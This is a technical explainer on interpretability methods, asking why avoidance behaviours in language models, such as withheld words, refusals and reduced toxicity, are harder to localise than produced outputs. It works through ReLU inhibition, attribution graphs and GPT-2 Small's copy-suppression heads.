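# Why avoidance behaviours in language models are harder to localise than behaviours that produce an output

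## What does it mean to localise a behaviour, and what counts as avoidance?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at those probabilities, and much of the work begins with localisation, which means identifying the parts of the model that cause a given behaviour and confirming the finding by intervening on those parts. The standard methods are easiest to follow when the model produces something a researcher can point to, such as "Paris" after the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". In an avoidance behaviour, the researcher has to explain why the model does not give an output it otherwise might, such as a repeated name, a swear word or help with a dangerous request. The question is whether such behaviours are harder to localise, and if so, why.

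### How a prompt becomes a prediction

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens*, a 2026 paper by Lincroft, Chan and colleagues about a teaching tool for people outside the field, reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then refines that vector.

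Every layer has two parts: attention heads and a feed-forward layer, also known as an MLP. The many attention heads work in parallel, moving information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. For example, a head at the last word of the prompt can read from "Eiffel" and "Tower" earlier in the prompt. The MLP works on one position at a time, and its individual units are called neurons. Each part adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, instead of overwriting it, and every later layer reads from that vector.

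*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. Information stays in it until a later component removes it, and the paper reports hints that some heads and neurons do this by reading information and writing out its negative. Architecturally, a suppressing component (one that makes a particular output less likely) is therefore no different in kind from one that promotes an output, because both work by adding to the stream.

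At the end the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, a step that researchers call unembedding. The result is one raw score per token, the logit. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(logit of w) / sum over all tokens v of exp(logit of v)

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that logits have no absolute scale, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A model can therefore make "Paris" unlikely either by lowering its logit or by raising the logits of other tokens, and the probability of "Paris" alone does not show which happened.

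Each run of the model produces one new token. To write a paragraph, the model appends that token to the text and runs again, so a polite reply or a refusal takes dozens or hundreds of separate predictions. The methods below all work most naturally on a single prediction.

### Tracing "Paris"

Because the final vector is a sum, the logit of "Paris" is a sum too, with one term for each component. Direct logit attribution reads off those terms. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, slightly simplified, a component c contributes

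contribution of c to "Paris" = (output of c) · (unembedding vector of "Paris")

where the dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A positive number means that the component pushes towards "Paris", and a negative one that it pushes away. (A normalisation step just before the unembedding complicates this a little. Researchers usually treat it as a fixed rescaling.) The method counts only what a component adds to the output directly. A head that matters because a later head depends on it can score near zero.

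The logit lens applies the model's unembedding to the whole residual stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third at "Tower" after layer 20. This is a quick way to watch an answer form, but it is easy to rely on too heavily. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that intermediate layers may organise information differently from the last one, and that the lens shows correlation, not cause. Some researchers fit a translation step to correct for the first problem, but the output then depends partly on how the lens was fitted. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one such lens on English text and another on Chinese text for the model Ministral-3-8B, and at one layer the two gave different top tokens on every prompt.

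To find what causes a behaviour, a researcher has to change something in the model. Ablation removes a component's contribution, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many prompts. If "Paris" then loses its lead, the component mattered, but its role is hard to identify. The same activations may encode that the text is English, that the sentence states a location and that the landmark is the Eiffel Tower, and ablation disturbs all of these. An answer can also disappear when the components changed were chosen at random. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared two ways of suppressing a model's original answer, one using sets of internal features (patterns of activation treated as units) labelled as relevant, the other using random sets matched for number and layer. In three of four subject areas, the success rates differed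 by no more than 25 percentage points. The match is loose, but it is close enough that an answer's disappearance alone is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

Activation patching is more controlled. It needs a contrast pair, two closely matched prompts that lead to different behaviour. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure with "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in":

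1. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the Colosseum prompt and record the output, "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.

If the third run gives "Paris", the overwritten activation carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts. In the PatchLens example, copying that layer-20 state at "Tower" into the Colosseum run was enough to change the answer, even though the logit lens had ranked "Paris" only third there.

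The usual score is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The subtraction cancels out the effect of any component that raises the logits of all city names equally. Zhang and Nanda rescale the score so that 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery of the original behaviour.

The parts of a model that activation patching identifies depend on which two prompts are compared. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre picks out the parts that process the landmark, while replacing "in the city of" with "in the country of" picks out the parts that select which fact to recall. Copying activations from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run tests whether they are sufficient for "Paris", and copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary. The results can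 differ because some models contain backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones, so a part the model normally uses can still fail the necessity test.

*Weight Patching* (2026) stresses that even a clean patching result showing that a component's activation is important does not prove that the capability sits in that component's own weights, since the component may only pass on what earlier ones computed.

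### How much of a behaviour has to be explained

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) defines localisation as finding which parts of a network matter for a chosen behaviour, leaving aside what those parts compute. The parts can be neurons, heads, whole layers, directions in the residual stream or paths through several of these. To test a hypothesis about which parts matter, the researcher replaces the values everywhere else with values from an unrelated input and measures how much the output changes. The change can be large or small, so localisation is a matter of degree, but if the hypothesis is right, the output should hardly change.

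They tried this on induction. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model continues with "athan", because one head marks which token preceded each token and a later head uses the mark to find the earlier "N" and copy what followed. In a two-layer model with no feed-forward parts, the simple version of this explanation accounted for 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. Including further paths through the first layer raised the figure to 48.6%. The explanation was still partial, even though induction produces a definite token, the model was a toy, and the mechanism was roughly known in advance. Explanations of avoidance behaviours should therefore not have to be complete to count as localising them.

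A fair comparison must also consider how many components an explanation uses, since anyone can explain all of a behaviour by naming the whole model. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a trade-off, in which recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. We can then test whether avoidance is harder to localise by applying comparable methods and effort to an avoidance behaviour and an output-producing behaviour that the same model shows about equally reliably. If it is, the parts found for the avoidance behaviour will account for less of it, or accounting for the same share will take more parts. A single well-understood suppressing component or a single failed search is not enough to settle the question.

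### Three kinds of avoidance

The simplest kind of avoidance lowers the score of a specific token. After "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the right continuation is "Mary", and the model may reach it partly by not repeating "John". Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a name that has already appeared twice. Direct logit attribution would immediately show its contribution of −1 to "John". Real models contain heads that do something similar, called copy suppression. They lower the score of a token that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the text. The logit lens can also help. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of models that miscount the letters in a word, tracks the score of the correct answer through the layers to find where the model suppresses it. In both cases the researcher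 knows beforehand which token to watch.

When a chat model refuses a dangerous request, it gives a substitute response, which might begin "I'm sorry, but I can't". A researcher can trace these recognisable opening words much as they would trace "Paris". Comparing refusal with compliance is harder, because a compliant answer could begin in many ways and no single token represents it. Refusal is avoidance by definition but still produces an output, so it is a useful test of whether the missing output is what makes avoidance hard to localise.

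The third kind makes a whole class of outputs rarer. A developer who trains a model to be less toxic wants fewer insults and threats in everything it writes. The avoidance may not happen at any particular moment, because the model may have written the same harmless sentence before the training. The behaviour can only be observed as a rate over many prompts, using some method of deciding what counts as toxic.

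The boundaries are not sharp. "Not swearing" could mean suppressing a short list of tokens or changing register more generally. An instruction not to use a particular word targets one token, but the model might comply by choosing a synonym or taking the sentence in a different direction.

### Four meanings of "harder to localise"

Avoidance behaviours may be harder to localise because they often have no specific output token to trace. Direct logit attribution requires a token's unembedding vector, and the logit lens is most informative when the continuation is a single predictable token. Lincroft and colleagues saw the importance of having a suitable token in a workshop with philosophy students. One student wanted to watch a model form a rhyme, but the model completed the first prompt with a more common word that did not rhyme, so the student had to rewrite the prompt to get the intended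 contrast. If the missing token is the only difficulty, the difficulty should largely disappear when a researcher can name the output the model is withholding.

Alternatively, the tests may be missing a compact cause. Zhang and Nanda found that scoring by probability can overlook attention heads that suppress an answer, while scoring by logit difference still detects them. If the measurement is at fault in this way, a better score should reveal the cause.

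Or the cause may really be spread across many components, each with a small effect, so that no short list accounts for much of the behaviour. This is a claim about the model itself, and of the four it would matter most to anyone hoping to inspect or edit a safety behaviour. It is easy to confuse with the other three, because a poor metric or a vague target can make a concentrated cause look diffuse.

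Finally, the behaviour may be ill defined. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a behaviour as a set of input-output pairs on a specific dataset, and they warn that an explanation which holds on one dataset often fails on another. "Names the right city for a landmark" is already close to such a set, but "is not toxic" first requires someone to choose the prompts and a way of scoring the replies. Two reasonable choices might lead to different components. A better method would not solve this problem, because the researcher has not yet specified what it should find.

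Evidence for one of these meanings is not evidence for the others, so the sections that follow test them separately.

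## Why does a missing output leave less to trace?

Suppose a user has told a model not to write "damn", and the next token can only be "damn", with a logit of 6, or "darn", with a logit of 4. The softmax gives "damn" a probability of e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁴), about 0.88, and "darn" the remaining 0.12. A suppressing component then subtracts 5 from the logit of "damn".

| | Logit of "damn" | Logit of "darn" | Probability of "damn" | Probability of "darn" |
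|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the component | 6 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| With the component | 1 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The model now nearly always writes "darn". To explain why, a researcher would naturally trace "darn", just as they would trace "Paris". Direct logit attribution splits its logit of 4 among the components that contributed to it, and the suppressing component gets a score of exactly 0, even though it alone changed the answer. To find that component, the researcher has to know that the model avoided "damn", and then score either "damn" itself, where the component contributes −5, or the logit difference between "darn" and "damn", where it contributes +5.

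Ablation gives a better chance of noticing the component. Removing it cuts the probability of "darn" from 0.95 to 0.12, and the model goes back to writing "damn", so the researcher can identify the forbidden word without having guessed it. The researcher cannot tell from the probabilities alone whether the component lowered the logit for "damn" or raised the logit for "darn", but can find out by checking each logit separately, as Heimersheim and Nanda recommend.

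### Suppression before the output

In this example, naming "damn" is enough to find the cause, but it would not be if the suppression happened in an earlier layer. For instance, a feature that detects an angry speaker might normally raise the logit of "damn". If another component keeps that feature from activating, the logit doesn't rise. Nothing lowers it either, so direct logit attribution on "damn" contains no negative term.

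A feature can be off in this way because the model passes its summed input, the pre-activation, through an activation function. The simplest, ReLU, returns the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the context contributes 3 to the feature and an inhibitor contributes −8. The pre-activation is −5, so the feature's value is ReLU(−5) = 0. The table shows the effect of weakening or removing the inhibition, first with this single inhibitor and then with two inhibitors that contribute −4 each.

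| Inhibitors | Intervention | Calculation | Feature's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, of −8 | None | ReLU(3 − 8) | 0 |
| One, of −8 | Halve it | ReLU(3 − 4) | 0 |
| One, of −8 | Remove it | ReLU(3) | 3 |
| Two, of −4 each | None | ReLU(3 − 4 − 4) | 0 |
| Two, of −4 each | Remove either one | ReLU(3 − 4) | 0 |
| Two, of −4 each | Remove both | ReLU(3) | 3 |

With one inhibitor, small changes have no effect at all. The gradient, which measures how fast the output responds to a tiny change in the input, is zero, so any method that estimates importance from this gradient gives the inhibitor a score of zero. Replacing the inhibitor with its average can fail for the same reason. If it contributes −4 on an average prompt, the replacement amounts to halving it, and the feature stays off. (Many language models use smoother functions than ReLU, which make the gradient tiny instead of exactly zero.)

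With two inhibitors, even complete removal fails to reveal their effect if the researcher removes them one at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this arrangement as an OR gate, in which either of two components is enough to produce the effect, and note that patching in the other direction works better. If the researcher starts with a prompt on which neither inhibitor is active, so that the feature has the value 3, and copies in one inhibitor from the original run, the result is ReLU(3 − 4) = 0. Either inhibitor is therefore enough to suppress the feature, although removing them one at a time made it seem that neither mattered.

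Redundancy is easier to see among components that promote a feature than among those that suppress it. If two components each added 4 to a feature that would otherwise be 3, its value would be 11, and removing one of them would lower it to 7. ReLU passes on this change because both values are above zero. It outputs zero for every negative value, so removing one suppressing component has no measurable effect if the others still keep the feature below zero.

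An inhibitor also has no effect on prompts where the feature would have been off anyway. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) addresses the reverse of this problem in image classifiers. It defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. A classifier can support the label "Irish setter" partly through the absence of other breeds' snouts. Standard attribution cannot show this evidence because it looks for the parts of a photograph that contributed to the label, and a photograph of a setter contains no other breed's snout.

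Their first fix is to compute the score for "Irish setter" on photographs of other dogs, where the snout is present and receives a negative attribution. Their second is to search for the input that minimises the pre-activation. They use the pre-activation because ReLU sets all negative values to zero. Attribution is noisy, and they caution that a negative score does not by itself prove a neuron encodes an absence. The equivalent for language models would be to look for whatever suppresses "damn" on prompts where the model would otherwise write it.

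### What attribution graphs leave out

Inactive features are a particular problem for attribution graphs, which trace an answer back through many intermediate steps at once. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They first built a substitute model that replaces Haiku's neurons with 30 million learned features, which are easier to interpret. Only a small share of these features is active on any one prompt, and the active ones become nodes in that prompt's graph. The graph's edges show how much each feature adds to or subtracts from later features and candidate next tokens. An edge's weight is the activation of the feature it starts from, multiplied by the strength of the connection.

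A fully suppressed feature has an activation of 0, so all its outgoing edges are 0 and by default the graph has no node for it. Later work has often kept this convention. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes only active features and holds every ReLU in the state it had on the given prompt, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) defines its feature nodes as those with an activation above zero.

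If the suppression of "damn" happened upstream, such a graph would leave out the feature that would have raised "damn". It would also leave out the inhibitor if suppressing this feature was all it did, because the inhibitor would then have no path to the output. The graph could still accurately show how "darn" got its logit, without showing that "damn" had been a close alternative. A component that lowers "damn" directly at the output is easier to find if the researcher includes "damn" among the candidate tokens, because the component is active and has a negative edge to "damn".

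Lindsey and colleagues had to trace features that were largely inactive when they compared a model's answers to two questions about athletes. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball". Asked about Michael Batkin, a name it does not recognise, it apologises and says it cannot find a record of him. The graph for the apology contained a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer". On the Jordan question, these features were off or only weakly active. The researchers took the features from the Batkin graph, traced their inputs on the Jordan question, and found that features for known people and known answers inhibited them.

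This worked because the Batkin question had activated the features that the Jordan question suppressed. Without such a comparison, a researcher would have millions of inactive features as candidates. They could ablate the active features one at a time and note which inactive ones switch on, but this would find nothing in the two-inhibitor example. Even with the right comparison, Lindsey and colleagues needed interventions much stronger than the features' natural activations to get interesting effects, and they took this as a sign that they had captured only part of the mechanism.

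In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built attribution graphs for image-generation models and traced each target feature's pre-activation instead of its activation. In the single-inhibitor example, their method would break the pre-activation of −5 into +3 and −8 and show where the −8 came from, even though the feature's activation is 0. This solves the problem for a feature the researcher has already picked, but it helps less with picking one, because each graph explains a single feature. To find their case studies, they inspected roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs. The sources in these graphs also still have to be active. If the inhibitor was active only because something had switched off a third feature, that third feature would be missing from the graph.

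Another gap is that a standard attribution graph misses features that are off but would switch on after an intervention, because it predicts changes only in features that were already active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied this gap with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In the pair that Li used for most comparisons, each autoencoder scores 32,768 features and keeps the 16 with the highest scores. Li's "margin graph" predicts how an intervention changes every feature's score, then picks the top 16 again. When Li removed one feature at a time in Pythia-70M, a small language model, the median error in predicting the next layer's features was 0.739 with the standard graph and 0.121 with the margin graph, on a scale where 0 is perfect and predicting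 no change scores 1.

The margin graph can also add up the predicted effects of removing several features together, as the two-inhibitor case requires. But although it predicted the features more accurately than the standard graph, it predicted the change in the model's output less accurately on a grammar task where the model has to choose the verb form that agrees with its subject.

Much of the gap may also come from the rule for selecting features. In the autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features, features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the total change (measured by its squared size). In a pair of ReLU autoencoders, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5%. A feature can miss the top 16 because others scored slightly higher, even if nothing suppressed it.

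So a researcher needs a way to tell suppressed features from merely inactive ones. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tried to do this by looking at how negative the pre-activation is. They compared simple sentences about an object, such as a shovel, with versions that added adjectives, such as a yellow shovel. The adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the features that had been active on the noun, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

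Bolik and colleagues then took the lost features that had been active earlier in the computation and sorted them by pre-activation. On the noun itself, around 80% were near zero and only a few were strongly negative. They conclude that these features had mostly been removed rather than pushed down by a negative component.

This is a useful warning against treating every missing feature as a suppressed one, but a pre-activation near zero does not show whether a particular feature was suppressed. An inhibitor that exactly cancels a real signal also produces zero, as in ReLU(3 − 3) = 0. Breaking the pre-activation into its contributions, as Mazur and colleagues do, would distinguish this case from a feature that received no input.

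Large negative contributions can also mislead. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) studied why an image fails to activate a feature in a vision model, such as why a "banana" feature stays off for a duck's bill. They report that when a model packs many features into the same space, interference between them can produce the same pattern of attributions as inhibition. The 80% figure from Bolik and colleagues' experiment may also not carry over to forbidden words, because the models in that experiment were adding an adjective and had no output to withhold.

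### Which alternative to not swearing?

A forbidden word usually has many alternatives besides "darn". Suppose "damn", at a logit of 6, competes with ten mild words at 4 each. "Damn" starts with a probability of 0.42 and each mild word with 0.06. After the suppressing component subtracts 5 from the logit of "damn", the probability of "damn" falls to 0.005 and that of each mild word rises to 0.10. The component looks minor if we measure only the word the model writes, because that word's probability rises by just four percentage points while that of "damn" falls by 42.

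The component still contributes 5 to the logit difference between "damn" and any one of the mild words. But that difference also includes contributions from whatever makes the mild word more likely than "damn" for unrelated reasons. If the researcher picks "gosh", components that handle old-fashioned speech may appear to be part of not swearing. Adding up the probabilities of all acceptable words avoids having to pick one, but the resulting score no longer splits neatly into one term per component.

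The researcher also has to choose a comparison prompt, and patching will find only the parts that respond to differences between the two prompts. Suppose the model completes "He hit his thumb with the hammer and shouted" with a mild word. If the comparison prompt is the same sentence with a note that swearing is allowed, patching should find the parts that respond to permission. If it is a sentence in which the man opens a present and shouts, patching is more likely to find the parts that detect a situation where people swear. Both are reasonable ways to study "not swearing", and they could point to different components without either result being wrong. Neither would find a suppressor that is equally active on both prompts, for instance because training had made the model mild in everything it writes.

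### Do produced outputs have the same problem?

Tracing a produced output also requires a comparison, and the choice of prompts changes the result for "Paris" too. Inactive features can also help explain behaviours other than avoidance. In the Jordan example, the model answered "Basketball" partly because features for not answering stayed off. Models can also have redundant components for producing an answer, such as backup heads.

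One difference is that when a model writes "Paris", the output contains the token to trace, but when it avoids "damn", the researcher has to name the missing word. This is often easy for a single forbidden word. The researcher can then use the logit difference between "darn" and "damn" just as they would use the one between "Paris" and "Rome", and a component that lowers "damn" at the output should be about as easy to find as one that raises "Paris". Naming what is missing is harder when the forbidden outputs form an open-ended class.

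The second difference is that making a specific output appear is much better evidence than making one disappear. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, the study in which random features removed an answer nearly as often as labelled ones, also tested replacing each answer with a specific other one. In all four subject areas, the most common result, seen in 36% to 66% of cases, was that the old answer disappeared but the new one failed to appear, which left generic or incoherent text. Removing an answer only requires pushing the top-ranked token below any other token, while installing one requires raising a particular token above all the others.

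For "Paris", the strong test is to copy a component into another run and see "Paris" appear. This test also copes with redundancy, because either of two redundant components can produce the answer by itself. For "damn", copying in an inhibitor and seeing the word disappear is the weak test, since all sorts of damage could have the same effect. The strong test is to remove the inhibitor and see "damn" come back, and this is the test that fails when a second inhibitor keeps the feature off. A researcher studying a redundant avoidance behaviour therefore has no test of a single component that is both strong and reliable. (If both components act directly on the logit of "damn", removing one still raises that logit measurably, even if the word does not return.)

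Combining the two tests avoids some of these problems. The researcher can copy components one at a time from the original run into a run where the model writes "damn", note which ones make the word disappear, and then remove all of those from the original run together. The first step will produce some false candidates, and removing many components at once may disturb the model in other ways. But if "damn" returns, random damage is an unlikely explanation, and the researcher can put components back one by one to see how many are needed to suppress the word.

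## What do negative name mover and copy-suppression heads do?

Researchers call the earlier "Mary" and "John" example indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to choose "Mary" without repeating "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, performs the task. They found heads that lower the score of "Mary", the correct answer, rather than the score of "John", which a head might be expected to suppress.

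Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, and the logit of "Mary" exceeded that of "John" by 3.56 on average. To find the heads directly responsible, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's contribution along only one route through the model. For each head, they replaced only its direct contribution to the output, using the head's activation from a similar sentence with three unrelated names.

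Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number first, then head number, both counted from zero) caused a large drop in the logit difference. These heads are the name movers, which attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Replacing heads 10.7 and 11.10 increased the logit difference, so in the normal run these two heads reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names as the name movers do, but write roughly the opposite. Wang and colleagues simulated each head attending fully to a name and checked whether that name was among the five tokens the head raised most. The name movers passed more than 95% of the time and an average head less than 20%. When the researchers flipped the sign of the heads' output, 10.7 and 11.10 passed 98% of the time and an average head 12%. They named these two heads negative name movers.

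These heads make the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues guessed that training keeps them because they help the model hedge. Training penalises confident mistakes heavily. They also found a hint that the heads do something more general. The negative name movers again made the correct next token less likely on sequences of random tokens, with no names or grammar, in which the second half repeated the first.

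### How GPT-2 Small avoids "John"

GPT-2 Small avoids "John" mainly through four other heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John"). These heads attend to the second "John" and pass information about the repeated name to the name movers, which therefore attend to "Mary" and copy it.

| Heads | Attend mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
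| Name movers | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| S-inhibition heads | The second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Negative name movers | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |

The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name occurred twice and one about where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in activations from sentences where one or both signals were reversed or unrelated. The results fitted a simple sum:

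logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

A value of 1 means the original signal, −1 means its reverse, and 0 means an unrelated name. Reversing both signals changed the measured logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads change what the name movers attend to, but they are easily mistaken for heads that directly lower the score of "John". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, a 2026 paper, reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 mistakenly describes them as suppressing the subject's logit. The difference matters for localisation because direct logit attribution can miss a head that only steers another head's attention, as it misses the upstream inhibitor in the "damn" example. Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads by first locating the name movers, then looking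 for heads that changed what the name movers attended to. They could work backwards like this because the task has a definite right answer.

### "All's fair in love and"

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, solved much of the puzzle of the negative name movers by leaving the names task behind. They asked what head 10.7 does on OpenWebText, an open replication of the web text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Their answer is copy suppression, which they illustrate with the phrase "All's fair in love and war". At the word "and", three things happen:

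1. Earlier layers predict that the next word is "love", copying it from the text.
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head adds to the residual stream a vector that points away from the unembedding vector of "love", which lowers the logit of "love".

When head 10.7 suppresses "love", "war" can become the top prediction even if the head does nothing to raise its score. Ablating 10.7 makes the model predict "All's fair in love and love". Head 10.7 therefore passes the strong test for a suppressing component, at least on this phrase.

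The same three steps explain the negative name movers. The name movers predict "Mary", which already appears in the sentence, so head 10.7 attends back to "Mary" and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the answer. In the first version of *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tested whether the name movers' prediction controls this attention. They replaced what the negative heads received from the name movers with activations from sentences about unrelated people. Normally the negative heads attend more to "Mary" than to "John". After the replacement, the gap was only 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10, where each head's total attention is 1.

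Head 10.7 can therefore lower the logit of "Mary" without representing it as the right answer, because it suppresses words that earlier layers are about to copy. The copied word happens to be correct in this task, but in ordinary text it is often wrong. In the OpenWebText example "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", the head lowers the logit of a third "Adobe" after the second one, which makes "passwords" more likely.

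McDougall and colleagues also checked how typical such cases are. They sampled from the 5% of predictions where head 10.7 helped the model most, which accounted for half of the head's benefit. In 80% of the sample, at least one token met three conditions, one for each step: it was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before the head, among the two earlier tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

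### Evidence from the head's weights

One set of an attention head's weights determines which earlier tokens the head attends to, and a separate set determines what it writes when it does. McDougall and colleagues could therefore test each half of the mechanism on GPT-2's whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, without choosing any prompts.

For the writing half, they calculated how every logit would change if the head attended to only one token. If head 10.7 suppresses what it attends to, attending to "love" should lower the logit for "love" more than almost any other. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token's logit was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the", whose earlier appearance does little to help predict whether they will come next.

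The result held up fairly well on real text. When head 10.7 gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time. In 42% of cases another token was suppressed more, and in 90% of those the other token was a related form, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The head seems to suppress a small group of related words instead of one exact token.

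To test the attention half, they supposed that the residual stream at the current position contained only one token's unembedding vector, such as that of "love", as if the model were already predicting that word. They then calculated which token in the vocabulary would attract the head's attention most strongly. For 95.72% of tokens, it was the same token.

GPT-2 Small uses the same stored vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens, so this could mean only that the head attends to earlier copies of the current input token. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the vector for a predicted token with the vector the model uses early in its computation for an input token, and the matches were much weaker. Attention in head 10.7 therefore depends on the token the model is predicting, not only on the current input token.

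Copy suppression is about the easiest kind of suppression to localise. The main difficulty in the previous section was that a researcher has to name the missing word. With copy suppression, the researcher can find that word in three ways, because it appears in the text, earlier layers visibly predict it, and the head attends to it. None of these conditions has to hold when a model avoids insulting someone.

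### How much of the head does this explain?

To find out how much else head 10.7 does, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that removes everything in the head except copy suppression. It keeps only the part of the head's output that lowers the prediction of the token it attends to, so attending to "love" can only lower the prediction of "love". It also keeps contributions only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model currently predicts most strongly, and replaces the rest with averages.

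They measured the damage with the KL divergence, which compares the model's original probabilities P with its probabilities Q after an intervention:

KL(P, Q) = sum over all tokens w of P(w) × log(P(w) / Q(w))

A value of 0 means that the intervention changed nothing. They averaged this value over OpenWebText, once for the ablation that keeps copy suppression and once for replacing the head's whole direct contribution to the output with its average. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is then

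effect explained = 1 − (average KL with only copy suppression kept) / (average KL with the whole contribution replaced)

For instance, if replacing the whole contribution gave an average KL of 0.100 and keeping only copy suppression gave 0.023, copy suppression would explain 77% of the effect. The actual results were close to this.

| Restrictions imposed on head 10.7 | Effect explained |
|---|---|
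| Attention only | 95.2% |
| Output only | 81.1% |
| Both | 76.9% |

On the 1% of predictions where the head mattered most, the figure with both restrictions rose to 88.1%.

McDougall and colleagues knew of no description of a language model component's complete role that was more comprehensive than theirs. Their description is a serious counterexample to any claim that suppressing components are inherently hard to understand, although the 76.9% figure needs some qualification.

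How much of head 10.7's effect copy suppression explains depends on the measure. KL divergence gives little weight to tokens that were already improbable, so it can miss a head's effect on them. The researchers also measured the change in loss, which is the negative log probability of the token that actually came next. Head 10.7 makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better. Copy suppression accounted for 82% of the head's net effect on loss, but only 45% when they counted the size of every change, whether it helped or hurt.

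Head 10.7's score should be compared with the scores of other late heads, not with zero. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same restrictions to other heads in the last three layers, they recovered more than half of the effect for many of these heads. Head 10.7 scored highest, but part of its score may reflect how much of any late head's effect the restrictions leave intact.

The attention restriction is also mild. It discards tokens that the model isn't predicting, but takes the head's attention to the remaining tokens as given. In their 2023 version, McDougall and colleagues tried a stricter restriction, recalculating the head's attention to each token using only the part of the residual stream that points towards predicting that token. This explained just 25% of the effect. Allowing for related word forms and fitting a separate adjustment for every token in the vocabulary raised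 the figure to 61%. Something else in the residual stream also guides the head's attention, and the researchers say they are not sure what it represents.

The researchers think the remainder is more likely to be copy suppression that their approximation failed to recognise than a different job altogether. The stricter version went badly wrong on 57 of the 6,000 predictions they examined, and in 39 of those the head had been attending most to a capitalised word. They also acknowledge that they can't say precisely when the head will suppress a word or how strongly.

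More important for localisation, 76.9% is a share of what head 10.7 does, not a share of a behaviour. McDougall and colleagues started with a head and worked out its function. Someone trying to localise "not repeating a word" would have to start with cases where the model avoids a repetition and measure how many of them depend on 10.7. The two shares can be very different. In the names task, 10.7 lowers the logit of "Mary" but the model still outputs "Mary", so the head is suppressing a token even though the model shows no avoidance behaviour.

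### One head, several apparent jobs

Before this work, head 10.7 could easily have seemed to be a specialised part of the circuit for choosing between names. Other researchers had separately described anti-induction heads. In the earlier "Nathan" example, an induction head makes "athan" more likely, while an anti-induction head attends to the same token and makes it less likely. McDougall and colleagues suspected that anti-induction heads and heads like 10.7 were the same heads. Once an induction head predicts "athan", which is already in the text, copy suppression should make it less likely.

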